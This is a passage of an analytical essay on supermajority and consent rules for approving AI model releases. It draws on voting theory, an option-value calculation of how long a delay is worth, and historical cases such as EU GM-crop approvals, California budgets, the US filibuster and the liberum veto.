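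McGann also argues that simple majority rule gives the worst-off minority the most protection. In one of his examples, eight voters form groups of three, three and two. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the group of two is as useful an ally as either larger group. If it needs six, the two larger groups can pass it without the smallest, which can't pass anything without both of them. If it needs seven, the smallest group can block new proposals, but it needs votes from both larger groups to change an arrangement that already harms it.

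A high threshold protects a minority from change only by making it harder for other minorities to get out of a situation that already harms them. The threshold that helps a town worried about attacks by a newly released AI model also hurts a town that is already under attack and waiting for a defensive tool.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules on grounds of respect. In *Counting the Many*, she argues that a democracy should presume that its citizens' judgments have equal merit, and that a supermajority rule gives more weight to the judgments of those who oppose change. In 2005, 57.7 percent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, and it won majorities in 77 of 79 districts. The old system stayed because the government had required 60 percent of the total vote.

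The best reply is that some harm is irreversible. If a chamber refuses a release, the losing voters can try again next month, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Schwartzberg accepts that unequal weighting may be justified in a few settings, such as juries, and high-risk deployment could plausibly be another. But the reply is weaker for closed models, and for responsive deployments, where waiting can also do irreversible harm.

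Schwartzberg's alternative for constitutional changes includes majority votes held at separate times. The legal scholar Eric Posner objects in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many* that this only favours the status quo in another way, and that she grants that people need some stability to plan their lives. He is right that two votes favour the status quo, but they don't give a minority a veto. A chamber could approve a discretionary release by two simple majorities three months apart, which would give members time to reconsider without letting 41 of them block it.

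Preferring to wait is justified if waiting avoids a loss that would be hard to reverse, or brings information that could change the decision. Someone who asks for delay should be able to name that loss or information. If they can't, they probably favour the status quo only because it is already in place.

### When nobody knows who will gain

Even rational voters can be biased towards the status quo. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how well-informed people who care only about their expected income can vote down a reform that would benefit most of them. The paper's example is free trade, but the same numbers work for AI.

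Suppose 100 workers vote on whether their industry should adopt an AI system. Forty have skills that the system would make more valuable, and each would gain $200 a month. Of the other 60, 20 would adapt and gain the same amount, while 40 would each lose $200 a month. The system would therefore benefit 60 workers and raise total income by $4,000 a month.

Everyone knows these figures, but none of the 60 knows who will adapt. Each sees a one-third chance of gaining $200 and a two-thirds chance of losing $200, for an average loss of about $67. All 60 vote no, and the proposal fails 60 to 40. If the industry had adopted the system before the vote, 60 workers would have voted to keep it: the 40 who supported the proposal and the 20 who turned out to adapt.

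Uncertainty can also lead people to approve a bad reform. Fernandez and Rodrik give an example in which everyone expects to gain but 70 percent lose. The losers then know who they are and can repeal the reform at the next vote. The bias towards the status quo arises because a mistaken rejection is less likely to be corrected. Voters who reject a reform don't find out who would have gained from it, so it tends to stay rejected.

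Trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey fit the pattern. Businesses opposed the reforms, authoritarian governments imposed them anyway, and businesses later became their strongest defenders. But Fernandez and Rodrik chose these countries as the leading cases of trade reform, so these examples provide little evidence about reforms that voters were right to reject.

Mistaken approvals can last too. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the original article, notes that people move into the activities that a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full information. Companies that had rebuilt their work around an AI model would probably also resist its withdrawal. Once a model's weights are published, voters can't reverse the approval, so the asymmetry that Fernandez and Rodrik describe disappears.

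A supermajority requirement adds to the bias. With a two-thirds threshold, the AI system in the example would fail the vote even if every worker knew their own future, because only 60 of them would gain.

### The value of waiting

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives *option value*. Suppose an irreversible release has an even chance of producing $100 million in benefits or $80 million in harm. Releasing now is worth $10 million on average. If three months of testing would show which outcome to expect, the developer could wait and release only in the good case. Waiting would be worth $50 million on average, so the option to wait is worth the $40 million difference, minus the cost of the delay.

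Having the option to wait can't make a single rational person worse off. Messner and Polborn (2012) found in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* that it can make a group worse off, and that a supermajority rule helps.

In one example that fits their model, a large electorate is considering an irreversible project that costs everyone $85 a year for up to two years. Each year, a random 60 percent of people get $100 from it and the others get nothing. People know whether they would benefit this year but not whether they would next year. The project is bad because it loses an average of $25 per person per year.

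Someone who would benefit this year gains $15 now and expects to lose $25 next year, a total loss of $10. If this year's vote were final, that person would vote no and the project would fail. But if the electorate can vote again next year, 60 percent will benefit then and approve it. The same person expects to lose $25 if the project waits until then, but only $10 if it is approved now, so it passes this year by simple majority. The option to wait has left the electorate worse off by $50 per person over the two years.

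A two-thirds threshold prevents this. Next year's 60 percent would fall short, so nobody has a reason to accept a bad project early. But with good projects, the higher threshold makes voters more willing to approve now, because they fear that the project will fail next time.

Messner and Polborn calculated that when people benefit half the time and project costs vary evenly, the best threshold is between about 63.6 percent and two thirds, however many people vote. If the group has only one chance to decide, a simple majority is best.

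The result depends on voters learning about their interests while the project is on hold. They might learn by watching another country try it, as European voters could watch an American AI release. The model fits badly when people already know which side they will be on, as a developer asking for approval does.

### When only use reveals the risk

If people can learn about a system only by using it, keeping it out of use has no option value. Laboratory tests can show a model's capabilities, but they reveal much less about how millions of people will misuse it or how its agents will interact with other companies' agents. After six more months without any deployment, decision-makers would know little more about those risks than before.

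Strulovici (2010) found in *Learning While Voting* that groups tend to experiment too little when they can learn about something new only by using it, because people who try it may lose control over whether it continues. This effect can be strong, as an example with three hospitals shows.

The hospitals share a network, so they must all use the same AI system or none. Their current arrangement is worth 100 to each. The new system has an even chance of suiting each hospital, and would be worth 120 to a hospital it suits and nothing to one it doesn't. A free trial would immediately reveal which hospitals it suits, and a majority would then decide whether to keep it.

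| Hospitals the system suits | Chance | Average value per hospital if a majority decides | Average value if all must agree to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 1/2 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 3/8 | 80 | 100 |
| Three | 1/8 | 120 | 120 |
| Expected value of the trial | | 95 | 102.5 |

If a majority vote will decide whether to keep the system after a free trial, all three hospitals vote against the trial, because each fears that the other two will force it to keep a system that is useless to it. Strulovici calls this danger the *loser trap*. If keeping the system requires unanimity, all three vote for the trial.

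Unanimity creates the opposite danger, *winner frustration*. One hospital that the system doesn't suit could end it, even if it were worth 300 to each of the other two. Strulovici proves that no fixed threshold is best in all cases, but that a threshold that rises over time on a set schedule can be. If a system is good, more and more people should discover that they benefit, so it should need more votes to continue. A consent rule could allow a small trial by simple majority, then require 55 percent to continue it after six months and 60 percent after a year.

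That schedule suits systems whose benefits appear gradually. With a dangerous AI model, the important news is more likely to be an accident or an attack, and each month without one makes people who haven't been harmed more confident. Strulovici finds that a majority may then keep using the system for too long, because it ignores the losses of people already harmed. The majority may still be too reluctant to start. A low threshold for stopping, like the one in Weitzman's rule for geoengineering, would help the people already harmed.

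In the laboratory study *Collective experimentation*, groups that decided by simple majority did better than groups under the rule that theory favoured, which barred them from voting partway through the experiment. The theory may be more reliable on why groups hesitate than on exactly which rule they need.

Compensation can also make people more willing to experiment. In *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, Bowen and Anesi find that a committee without veto holders can reach the best level of experimentation if its members can transfer even small amounts of money to one another. Committees with veto holders need larger transfers. A developer could apply this by insuring the first users of a new model against losses.

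### What happens after a refusal

Refusing a release preserves the status quo only if nothing else changes. McGann similarly points out that a high threshold keeps the wording of a law in place, but new technology can change what the law does. If a chamber refuses one release while rivals keep deploying, people will face the rivals' models without any protection the refused model would have offered.

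The deciders should therefore compare a release with what will probably happen without it. For Mythos Preview, the likely alternative was that software flaws would go unrepaired and rivals would catch up. When a release is discretionary and has no close rival, withholding it may leave things much as they are now.

Lawmakers can also choose a different default. Suppose 55 of 100 members want a full release, 45 want none, neither side will compromise, and departing from the default takes 60 votes.

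| Default | Result | What it takes to change the result | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | Nobody gets the model | 60 votes to release | Irreversible releases that can wait |
| Limited deployment | Selected users get the model | 60 votes to widen access or end it | Closed models whose risks appear only in use |
| Approval unless blocked | Everyone gets the model | 60 votes to block | Reversible releases where delay is costly |

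The members and their opinions are the same in all three rows, so the default alone determines the result.

Limited deployment is probably the best starting point for most closed models, because it gives decision-makers evidence while exposing fewer people to risk. It needs a cap on users and a lower threshold for ending the trial than for expanding it. It isn't suitable for open weights, since a single recipient can share them with everyone else.

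Making approvals expire can shift the burden of assembling votes from a release's opponents to its supporters. Suppose 62 of 100 members approve a release, and a year later support has fallen to 50. If revoking a permanent approval takes 60 votes, opponents need ten more votes to end the release. If the approval instead expires after a year and renewing it takes 60 votes, supporters need ten more to continue the release. The drawback is uncertainty for hospitals and companies that depend on the model.

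Lawmakers could make refusals expire too. A refusal might turn into a limited trial after 60 days unless 60 members voted to extend it, so opponents of a responsive deployment couldn't block it just by waiting. Expiring refusals would be dangerous for irreversible deployments, and expiring approvals would be useless because the deployment couldn't be undone.

### Why a lasting default divides voters

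Whether an approval expires also affects how parties vote the first time. Suppose party B normally opposes wide access to a hacking model but would support it during a wave of attacks. If both parties must agree to end access, B has a reason to refuse it even during the attacks, because party A could keep the model in use after the attacks stop.

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model this situation with two parties whose preferences change over time. A policy stays in force until both agree to replace it, so each party sometimes votes against its current preference in order to secure a better default for later. In an example from their 2011 draft, the parties' real preferences conflict 34 percent of the time, but their votes conflict 77 percent of the time.

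Each party expects the other to be stubborn, so it expects the default to last. That makes the default more important to control, which makes both parties more stubborn. If both are patient enough, they can reach complete gridlock even with very similar preferences. The 34 and 77 percent figures come from chosen parameters in a model with only two policies, so they illustrate how large the effect could be and aren't estimates for any real legislature.

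Dziuda and Loeper (2018), in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, found that the polarisation grows with the degree of consensus a rule demands. A high threshold therefore makes change harder both by requiring more votes and by making members less willing to give them. In the draft's model, the effect disappears under simple majority because the deciding voter can always change the policy back.

In the 2018 article, Dziuda and Loeper also find that voters' behaviour counteracts any bias built into the rule. This is a problem for consent rules that make it easy to halt a model and hard to restart it. Supporters of the model may resist even a brief halt they think is sensible, because they expect opponents to block the restart.

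The 2011 draft recommends sunset clauses, which end a policy on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Parliament must renew Britain's income tax every year, for example. If a policy will lapse however anyone votes today, each party can judge it on its current merits. An emergency approval for an AI model should therefore have an end date, and so should a halt. For recurring emergencies, the draft suggests making the default depend on conditions. For instance, the default could be limited deployment during a confirmed wave of attacks and no deployment at other times.

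### How long a delay is worth

Whether a particular delay is worthwhile depends on what it costs each month and how much danger it removes. Let B be the benefit lost in a month, q the current chance that the release causes a disaster, H the cost of that disaster, and r the fraction by which another month of testing and repair reduces q. Another month is worth waiting for when

q × r × H > B.

The break-even chance of disaster is therefore B/(rH).

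Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would bring $200 million in benefits a month for several years but has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. Each month of work before release removes one fifth of the remaining chance. Another month's delay breaks even when the remaining chance is 1 percent, because the work then reduces the expected loss by $200 million, which equals the benefits lost by waiting.

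| Month of delay | Chance of disaster, start to end of month | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% to 1.60% | $400 million | $200 million |
| 2 | 1.60% to 1.28% | $320 million | $200 million |
| 3 | 1.28% to 1.02% | $256 million | $200 million |
| 4 | 1.02% to 0.82% | $205 million | $200 million |
| 5 | 0.82% to 0.66% | $164 million | $200 million |

The best delay is four months, which leaves society about $380 million better off than immediate release would. A delay of about eight and a half months cancels that gain. If the deciders take a year to agree, society is about $540 million worse off than if the developer had released the model immediately, even though the model is much safer by then.

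Suppose the release is responsive and would also prevent $300 million a month in attacks. Each month of delay then costs $500 million, more than the $400 million of expected harm that the first month avoids, so the model should go out immediately. Competition from rivals can also weaken the case for delay. If the release would prevent no attacks but rivals' models would cause half of the avoided harm anyway, the first month of delay avoids only $200 million of harm, which equals the lost benefit.

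The answer depends heavily on r. If a month of testing removed only 5 percent of the danger, the first month would avoid $100 million in expected harm and wouldn't be worth its cost. If the danger could be discovered only through use, r would be zero and no delay would be worth its cost. Decision-makers would then have to choose whether to release the system, run a limited trial or refuse it permanently.

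The larger the possible disaster, the stronger the case for waiting. If the first example involved a $1 trillion disaster instead of a $100 billion one, the break-even chance would fall to 0.1 percent and the best delay would grow to 14 months. There is no agreed value of H for a disaster that could kill most people, so the formula can't be used to decide whether to wait or to refuse permanently.

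## How supermajority rules have performed in ordinary decisions

For more than two decades, European governments have voted on new genetically modified (GM) crops under a supermajority rule, after a scientific safety review. Of the long records, this one most resembles the consent rules proposed for AI. California's budget rule, the US Senate's filibuster and vetoes held by single states or deputies have less to do with technology, but they show what happens when the default changes or when one member can block everyone else.

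### Crop approvals in the European Union

A company needs authorisation to sell or plant a GM crop in the EU. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first assesses the risk to people, animals and the environment. If its opinion is favourable, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts an approval and puts it to a committee of experts from the member states. If that committee doesn't settle the matter, an appeal committee of more senior representatives votes.

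Both committees decide by *qualified majority*. Since November 2014, this has meant at least 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Before that, states had weighted votes, and in the later years a decision needed about 74 percent of them. Rejecting a crop also requires a qualified majority, so an abstention makes it harder for either side to win.

If neither side gets a qualified majority, the result is "no opinion" and the Commission decides. According to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), EU law doesn't let the Commission leave an application unanswered indefinitely, and the Commission can't easily justify banning a product that EFSA considers safe. The formal default is therefore approval.

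An informal vote in February 2014 on an insect-resistant maize called 1507 shows how much the default matters. Nineteen EU states opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. The maize would have lost badly under a consent rule, but under the rule in force the result counted as no opinion.

EU member states usually deadlocked when voting on whether to authorize genetically modified (GM) crops. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) examined 118 ballots on 50 GM plants between 2003 and 2015 and found a qualified majority in only one, while the European Commission's own review found none.

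Expert committees across all areas of EU policy held 1,946 votes in 2012, and only 82 of them, about 4 percent, ended without an opinion. Enough governments agree on most subjects to meet the threshold, but they formed lasting camps on GM crops, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the deadlock there.

### Whether the votes tracked risk

The votes do not seem to have filtered crops by risk, since that would have led most governments to support some crops and oppose others. In Smart and colleagues' statistical model of votes at the appeal stage, the voting country alone gave a score of 0.44 on a measure of fit where zero means that the model explains nothing. Adding the year, the type of plant, its new trait, its intended use and the developer's home region raised the score only to 0.47. The Netherlands supported every crop at that stage, and Austria opposed every one.

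The Commission drew a similar conclusion because the reasons governments gave were most often not scientific. Smart and colleagues also cite Mühlböck and Tosun, who linked the votes to public fear of GM organisms, the shares of farm employment and organic farming, and the voting minister's party.

The governments' votes are partly defensible. EFSA had already judged these crops safe, so any remaining differences in risk may have been small. The small differences in voting that Smart and colleagues found are also consistent with concern for the environment. Governments were most favourable to a carnation with altered petal colour and least favourable to oilseed rape, which can cross with wild relatives. In the first committee, they were less willing to approve crops for growing than for food and feed, though few applications were for growing. Protecting organic farmers is also a legitimate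 aim, even when a crop is safe to eat.

Still, the vote filtered almost entirely by politics. EFSA did the filtering by risk, before any government voted.

Later evidence mostly supports EFSA's judgment. CAST, a US council for agricultural science, argues that experience since 1996, on billions of acres, has confirmed early predictions that the process of genetic engineering is safe. In 2016, the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food, but described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major agricultural problem. Given these reviews, many of the no votes were probably mistaken as judgments of safety. The reviews can't show whether the governments would have stopped a crop whose danger EFSA had missed, because no such crop is known to have come to a vote.

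### Imports went through and planting did not

By 2015, the EU had approved 61 GM crops for import and processing but allowed farmers to grow only one. The United States had approved 115 for growing. The EU's voting threshold was the same for imports and planting, so it can't explain why the EU approved so many more crops for import. When votes on imports deadlocked, the Commission generally approved the crop, but it was much slower to approve planting.

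Maize 1507 is the clearest example. Its developer applied for approval in 2001, and in 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* describes another deadlock over the maize in 2017. Eriksson, Sagi and colleagues (2019) still listed a different insect-resistant maize, MON810, as the only GM crop that EU farmers could grow. The default of approval did little to get crops planted when the Commission, which was responsible for applying it, preferred to wait.

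MON810 received its qualified majority in 1998, when the EU had 15 members. In 2013 farmers grew it on 148,660 hectares, about 1.5 percent of the EU's maize area, with more than nine tenths of those hectares in Spain. Smart and colleagues note that developers came to avoid applying for permission to plant in the EU. Counts of refusals omit the applications that developers never submitted.

The EU largely kept GM crops off its own farmland but continued to import them as animal feed. In 2013, about 90 percent of its feed imports came from countries where roughly nine tenths of soybean land was planted with GM varieties. Similarly, if a country refused to let developers release an AI model, its companies could still buy services from foreign firms that used the model.

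Policy Options' *Is Canada's agricultural regulatory system competitive* (2017) reports that the German company BASF waited 13 years for approval of a genetically modified potato. In January 2012, BASF announced that it was moving its plant science division to the United States, partly because of that wait. It later withdrew the potato.

But approval can be slow without a supermajority rule. *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) found that EU approvals took an average of 1,763 days between 1996 and 2015. American approvals, which officials decide without a vote of the states, took an average of 2,467 days between 1998 and 2015. The American count includes field trials and the European one starts with the application, so the figures don't prove that Europe was faster, but they make it hard to attribute all of the European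 delay to the vote.

Opponents of GM crops also dislike the system. Greens/EFA's *Thirty six objections and counting* (2019) says the European Parliament had passed 36 objections to draft approvals since December 2015 "in vain". In 34 of those cases, governments had also failed to reach a qualified majority. The Commission could therefore approve a crop without broad support from governments and against Parliament's wishes. Anyone who applied the EU's threshold to AI without considering what happens when it isn't met might get the same result.

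### The 2015 opt-out and the 2026 law

In 2015, the EU tried to break the deadlock by letting each state ban the planting of an approved crop on its territory, for reasons other than health or environmental risk. It hoped that governments would stop blocking crops across the EU once they could ban them at home. Seventeen countries and four regions used this power to exclude MON810 or crops still awaiting approval.

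Smart and colleagues doubted that letting countries opt out of planting would produce a qualified majority, because France, Germany or Italy would have to vote for planting elsewhere in the EU while opposing it at home. The 2017 deadlock over maize 1507 supports their view. The Commission also proposed an opt-out for imported food and feed, but Parliament rejected it. In March 2019, governments again failed to decide on GM food and feed from Monsanto, according to Agence Europe's *Due to a lack of sufficient majority, experts of Twenty-eight were unable*.

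The EU then changed which plants need a vote. In July 2023, the Commission proposed a law on new genomic techniques, mainly gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. The law itself needed a qualified majority of governments, which it lacked for almost three years.

For the EU Council to deregulate plants bred with new genomic techniques (NGTs), the states in favor had to represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. European Biotechnology's *Germany blocks deregulation of NGT breeds* reports that an early attempt failed because ten states voted no and Germany abstained, which together was enough to block it. The German minister feared for the organic and GM-free markets. In June 2024, 18 states were ready to support a compromise, but they had only 62 percent of the population, as Nordot reported. In April 2026, 18 states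 with 66.59 percent of the population voted yes, and the Council approved the deregulation, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026).

The two lists of opponents show that Poland had moved from opposition to support, while Romania had moved the other way. Poland has about twice as many people, so the swap was enough to reach the required majority. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops, says patents had been the main dispute and thinks the final text leaves that problem unsolved because its measures on patents aren't binding. The outcome therefore depended more on one large country's position than on any new finding about safety.

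Parliament gave the text final approval without amendment on June 17, 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden* (2026). The rules should apply from mid-2028.

The law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2 and stay under the existing GM rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't enter category 1.

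The Council of the EU's text sets out how a developer gets category 1 status before a field trial. A national authority has 30 working days to check a complete request. Other states and the Commission then have 20 days to object with reasons. If nobody objects, the authority decides within another 10 working days, so the whole process takes up to about 11 weeks. If somebody objects, the Commission consults EFSA and prepares a decision within 45 working days. The member states advise the Commission on that decision through a committee, but a deadlock in the committee can't block it.

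This gives one state the power to force a second look but not to block. A consent rule for AI could treat minor updates to an already approved model the same way. An update would go to expert review if any decider objected, and would otherwise go ahead.

*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) supports lighter rules because meeting the old requirements often cost tens of millions of euros, which kept out all but large multinationals, and because conventional tests generally can't distinguish small edits from natural mutations. Austria objects that dropping risk assessment for category 1 plants violates the precautionary principle and denies consumers a choice (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*). In a statement to the Council of the EU (2026), Slovenia also complained about labelling, traceability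 and the loss of national control.

Austria's objection matters most if two plants with equally small edits can carry very different risks. The size of a change to DNA doesn't by itself determine its effect. The same problem would arise in AI if lawmakers exempted every update below a certain size, because a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

### California's budget

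California used to require two thirds of each legislative chamber to pass a budget. In November 2010, voters adopted Proposition 25, which lowered the threshold to a simple majority and stopped legislators' pay for each day the budget was late. Voters kept the two-thirds rule for raising taxes and, on the same day, extended it to many fees.

From 1980 to 2010, governors signed 10 of 31 budgets before the fiscal year began on July 1, and the 2010 budget was about 100 days late. From 2011 to 2025, all 15 budgets were on time.

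Factors other than the lower threshold may also have helped California pass its budgets on time. In *Late Budgets* (2012), Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen found that 23 percent of American state budgets from 1988 to 2007 were late. Delays were more common when money was short and when different parties shared power. After 2010, one party controlled California's government, and the state's economy grew for several years.

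Two comparisons suggest that the threshold still mattered. From 1999 to 2003, Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, but the last three of their five budgets were late because they needed Republican votes under the old rule. In 2020, the state passed its budget on time despite a forecast gap of about $54 billion caused by the pandemic, although Democrats then held two thirds of both chambers and could have met the old threshold too. The loss of pay may also have hurried legislators, and nobody can fully separate its effect from that of the lower threshold because the two changes came together.

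California's old two-thirds rule for passing budgets let a few legislators trade their votes for unrelated concessions. In February 2009, Abel Maldonado, a Republican state senator, helped pass a package of budget cuts and tax increases after legislative leaders agreed to put a new system of primary elections on the ballot.

That leverage was stronger because of what happened when the two sides failed to agree. Without a budget, the state loses its authority to make many payments, which hurts both sides, and each can wait for the other to give in. If a tax increase fails, the old rates continue, which suits its opponents. Expiring approvals for AI models would put pressure on both sides, as a late budget does.

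California's two-thirds rule for taxes moved decisions from the legislature to the ballot. In 2011, Governor Jerry Brown couldn't get enough Republican votes to extend temporary taxes, so he took a tax increase to the voters. They approved it in November 2012 with about 55 percent of the vote, less than the two-thirds required in the legislature.

It is hard to tell whether such rules lower taxes, because states that dislike taxes may be more likely to adopt them. To address this, Brian Knight's *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases* (2000) compares each state with itself over time, which removes the influence of any lasting attitude to taxes. It also uses differences in how easily states can amend their constitutions, which affect whether a state adopts a supermajority rule but shouldn't directly affect its taxes.

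Both methods in Knight's study indicated that supermajority rules reduced taxes. The second is valid only if constitutions that are easy to amend lead to lower taxes solely through these rules, which is doubtful where voters can also use amendments to limit spending. The study shows that a high threshold restrains what it covers, but it doesn't show whether the rules block the right tax increases, since lower taxes aren't necessarily better.

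### Sixty votes in the US Senate

Ending debate on most bills in the US Senate takes 60 of 100 votes, although passing them takes only a majority. Senators who use this rule to block a bill are *filibustering* it. The threshold has been three fifths since 1975 and was two thirds before that. If a bill falls short, existing law stays in place.

The clearest cases of supermajority rules wrongly blocking bills are in civil rights. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but southern senators and their allies stopped them. No federal law against lynching took effect until 2022. Sarah Binder and Steven Smith show in *Politics or Principle?* (1997) that the filibuster killed measures with majority support, especially on civil rights, and did not merely delay them.

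The laws that the filibuster blocks today are hard to count, because leaders seldom spend time on a bill they expect to lose. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee tracked the majority party's priorities since the 1980s. They found that even when one party controlled Congress and the presidency, disagreements within that party stopped more of its priorities than the filibuster did. In 2017, for example, Republicans tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act under a procedure that needed only a majority, and lost 49 to 51. The filibuster blocks many bills, but abolishing it wouldn't let a majority party pass everything it promises.

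Curry and Lee also found that most new laws have substantial support from both parties. The 60-vote rule probably contributes, because a majority usually has to win over some opponents. The 2021 infrastructure law, for example, passed the Senate by 69 to 30. But the major tax and spending laws of 2017, 2022 and 2025 passed with no votes from the minority party under *reconciliation*, a procedure that exempts certain budget bills from the filibuster.

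That contrast exaggerates the effect, since leaders choose reconciliation for bills they don't expect the other party to support. It also shows how an exemption can weaken a consent rule, because the majority has a reason to fit its most divisive plans into the exempt procedure.

Presidents can also get around a supermajority rule. In December 2010, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children won 55 votes to 41 in the Senate, five short of the 60 it needed. In 2012, the Obama administration protected many of the same people from deportation by executive action. The Trump administration tried to end the programme in 2017, and years of litigation followed. Policy changed despite the Senate's refusal, but through one branch of government and in a less secure form.

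Researchers disagree about how generally legislative deadlock leads presidents to act alone. William Howell argued in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that presidents do so more often when Congress is too divided to respond. Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower found in 2016 that in recent decades presidents have issued fewer executive orders when the opposing party controlled Congress, which they attribute to Congress's greater capacity to resist. Both findings suggest that unilateral action depends on whether Congress can resist it. A consent rule for AI would need a court or legislature able to resist the executive, which could otherwise use emergency powers whenever it disliked the result of a vote.

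### One government's veto

EU foreign policy generally requires unanimity, though a government can abstain without blocking a decision. Governments have often used the threat to withhold consent to bargain over unrelated issues. After Belarus's disputed election in August 2020, EU governments broadly agreed on sanctions. Cyprus had no real objection to them, but held them up until October because it wanted a firmer line on Turkey's gas drilling.

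Hungary has used its veto more often. In May 2022, it delayed an embargo on Russian oil for several weeks until the other governments exempted oil that arrived by pipeline. At a meeting in December 2023, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. At the same meeting, Hungary blocked a 50 billion euro aid package for Ukraine, which needed unanimity because it changed the EU's long-term budget. Hungary agreed to the package in February 2024.

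Most of these vetoes delayed or weakened decisions instead of ending them. By October 2025, the EU had adopted 19 packages of sanctions against Russia, all by unanimity. Defenders of the rule can also point out that small states accept a common foreign policy partly because larger ones can't outvote them.

EU governments have looked for ways to avoid the unanimity requirement. Sanctions on Russian assets used to expire every six months unless every member state agreed to renew them. The expiry date was meant as a check on the sanctions, but the need for unanimity gave Hungary a regular chance to make demands. In December 2025, the EU used an economic emergency provision that needs only a qualified majority to keep the Russian central bank's assets frozen without those renewals.

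### The liberum veto

Poland–Lithuania took unanimity further than any other large European state. Under the *liberum veto*, one deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end a session and cancel everything already agreed in it. A deputy first broke up a Sejm this way in 1652, and others did so repeatedly over the next century. In the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed laws. Rich nobles and foreign governments could paralyse the state by bribing a single deputy.

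Local assemblies took over some of the parliament's work on taxation and military organisation. Nobles could also form a *confederation*, an emergency association whose parliament decided by majority. Reformers used one to prepare the constitution of May 1791, which abolished the veto. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

Historians have long disagreed about how far the veto caused this collapse. In the nineteenth century, scholars in Kraków tended to blame Poland's own institutions, while those in Warsaw put more weight on its neighbours. Two of those neighbours, Russia and Prussia, agreed in 1764 to preserve the veto because a weak Poland suited them. Other historians see the veto mainly as a symptom of a state that a few great families already controlled. Dalibor Roháč has argued that unanimity originally made sense in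 a country with several religions because it reassured each group that the others couldn't impose their will on it.

Foreign support for Poland's veto is good evidence that the veto did harm, since hostile governments wouldn't have protected a rule that made Poland stronger. That support is weaker evidence that the veto alone destroyed the country, which had also suffered long wars and faced three much larger armies.

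### Errors and escape routes compared

Outside crop approval, there is no agreed test of whether a decision was right, so the table's entries on false approvals and false refusals are judgments. A false refusal here means a decision that most of the deciders wanted, or later accepted, but that the rule stopped or seriously delayed.

| Case | Threshold | Default | False approvals | False refusals | Where decisions moved |
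|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU crop approvals | Qualified majority, for or against | The Commission decides | No clear safety failure, but many approvals without broad consent | Probably many for planting, few for imports | The Commission, national bans, foreign farms |
| California budgets until 2010 | Two thirds of each chamber | No new budget, many payments stop | No clear evidence | Frequent delays | Deals on unrelated issues |
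| California taxes | Two thirds of each chamber | Old taxes continue | No clear evidence | Some increases that voters later approved | Ballot measures |
| US Senate | 60 of 100 to end debate | Existing law continues | Hard to identify | Civil rights laws, some immigration reform | Reconciliation, executive action |
| EU foreign policy | Every state, apart from abstainers | No new policy, and sanctions lapse | Hard to identify | Mostly delays and weaker measures | Procedures that need only a qualified majority |
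| Liberum veto | Every deputy | The whole session's laws fail | Few, since little passed | Many | Local assemblies, confederations |

The near-empty column for false approvals doesn't prove that the rules prevented mistakes. Nobody can observe the bad laws or dangerous crops that would have passed under a lower threshold, while a late budget or a blocked civil rights bill is easy to see. Supporters of consent rules can fairly say that such a record always makes caution look worse than it is.

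The last column shows that in every case, people who couldn't get enough votes found another way to decide, usually one that needed less agreement. For AI, the easiest alternatives would be using the system internally, releasing it from another country, or getting an order from the executive. A consent rule that leaves these options open may change who makes the risky decision without making it safer.

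## Whether consent rules allow a fast response to real threats

The case for consent rules depends on the assumption that people who usually disagree will quickly agree when a threat is real. Votes on war provide the longest record for testing that assumption, because legislators and governments have had to distinguish wars they were forced to fight from wars they chose, often within days. No legislature has yet voted on an AI release during a crisis, so the lessons for AI are indirect.

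### Votes in the US Congress

Congress can act fast after an attack. President Roosevelt asked it to declare war on Japan on December 8, 1941, the day after Pearl Harbor, and both chambers agreed that day with one vote against. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*, Congress has declared war 11 times. Ten of those declarations have recorded tallies, and only the one against Britain in 1812 won less than two thirds of the votes. Since 1942, presidents who wanted approval have asked Congress to authorise force rather than declare war.

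| Decision | House | Senate | Time to final vote | Two thirds of each chamber? | Majority of each party in both chambers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | 388–1 | 82–0 | Same day | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam, 1964 | Unanimous | 88–2 | 2 days | Yes | Yes |
| Kuwait, 1991 | 250–183 | 52–47 | 4 days | No | No |
| September 11 attackers, 2001 | 420–1 | 98–0 | 3 days | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq, 2002 | 296–133 | 77–23 | 22 days | Yes | No |

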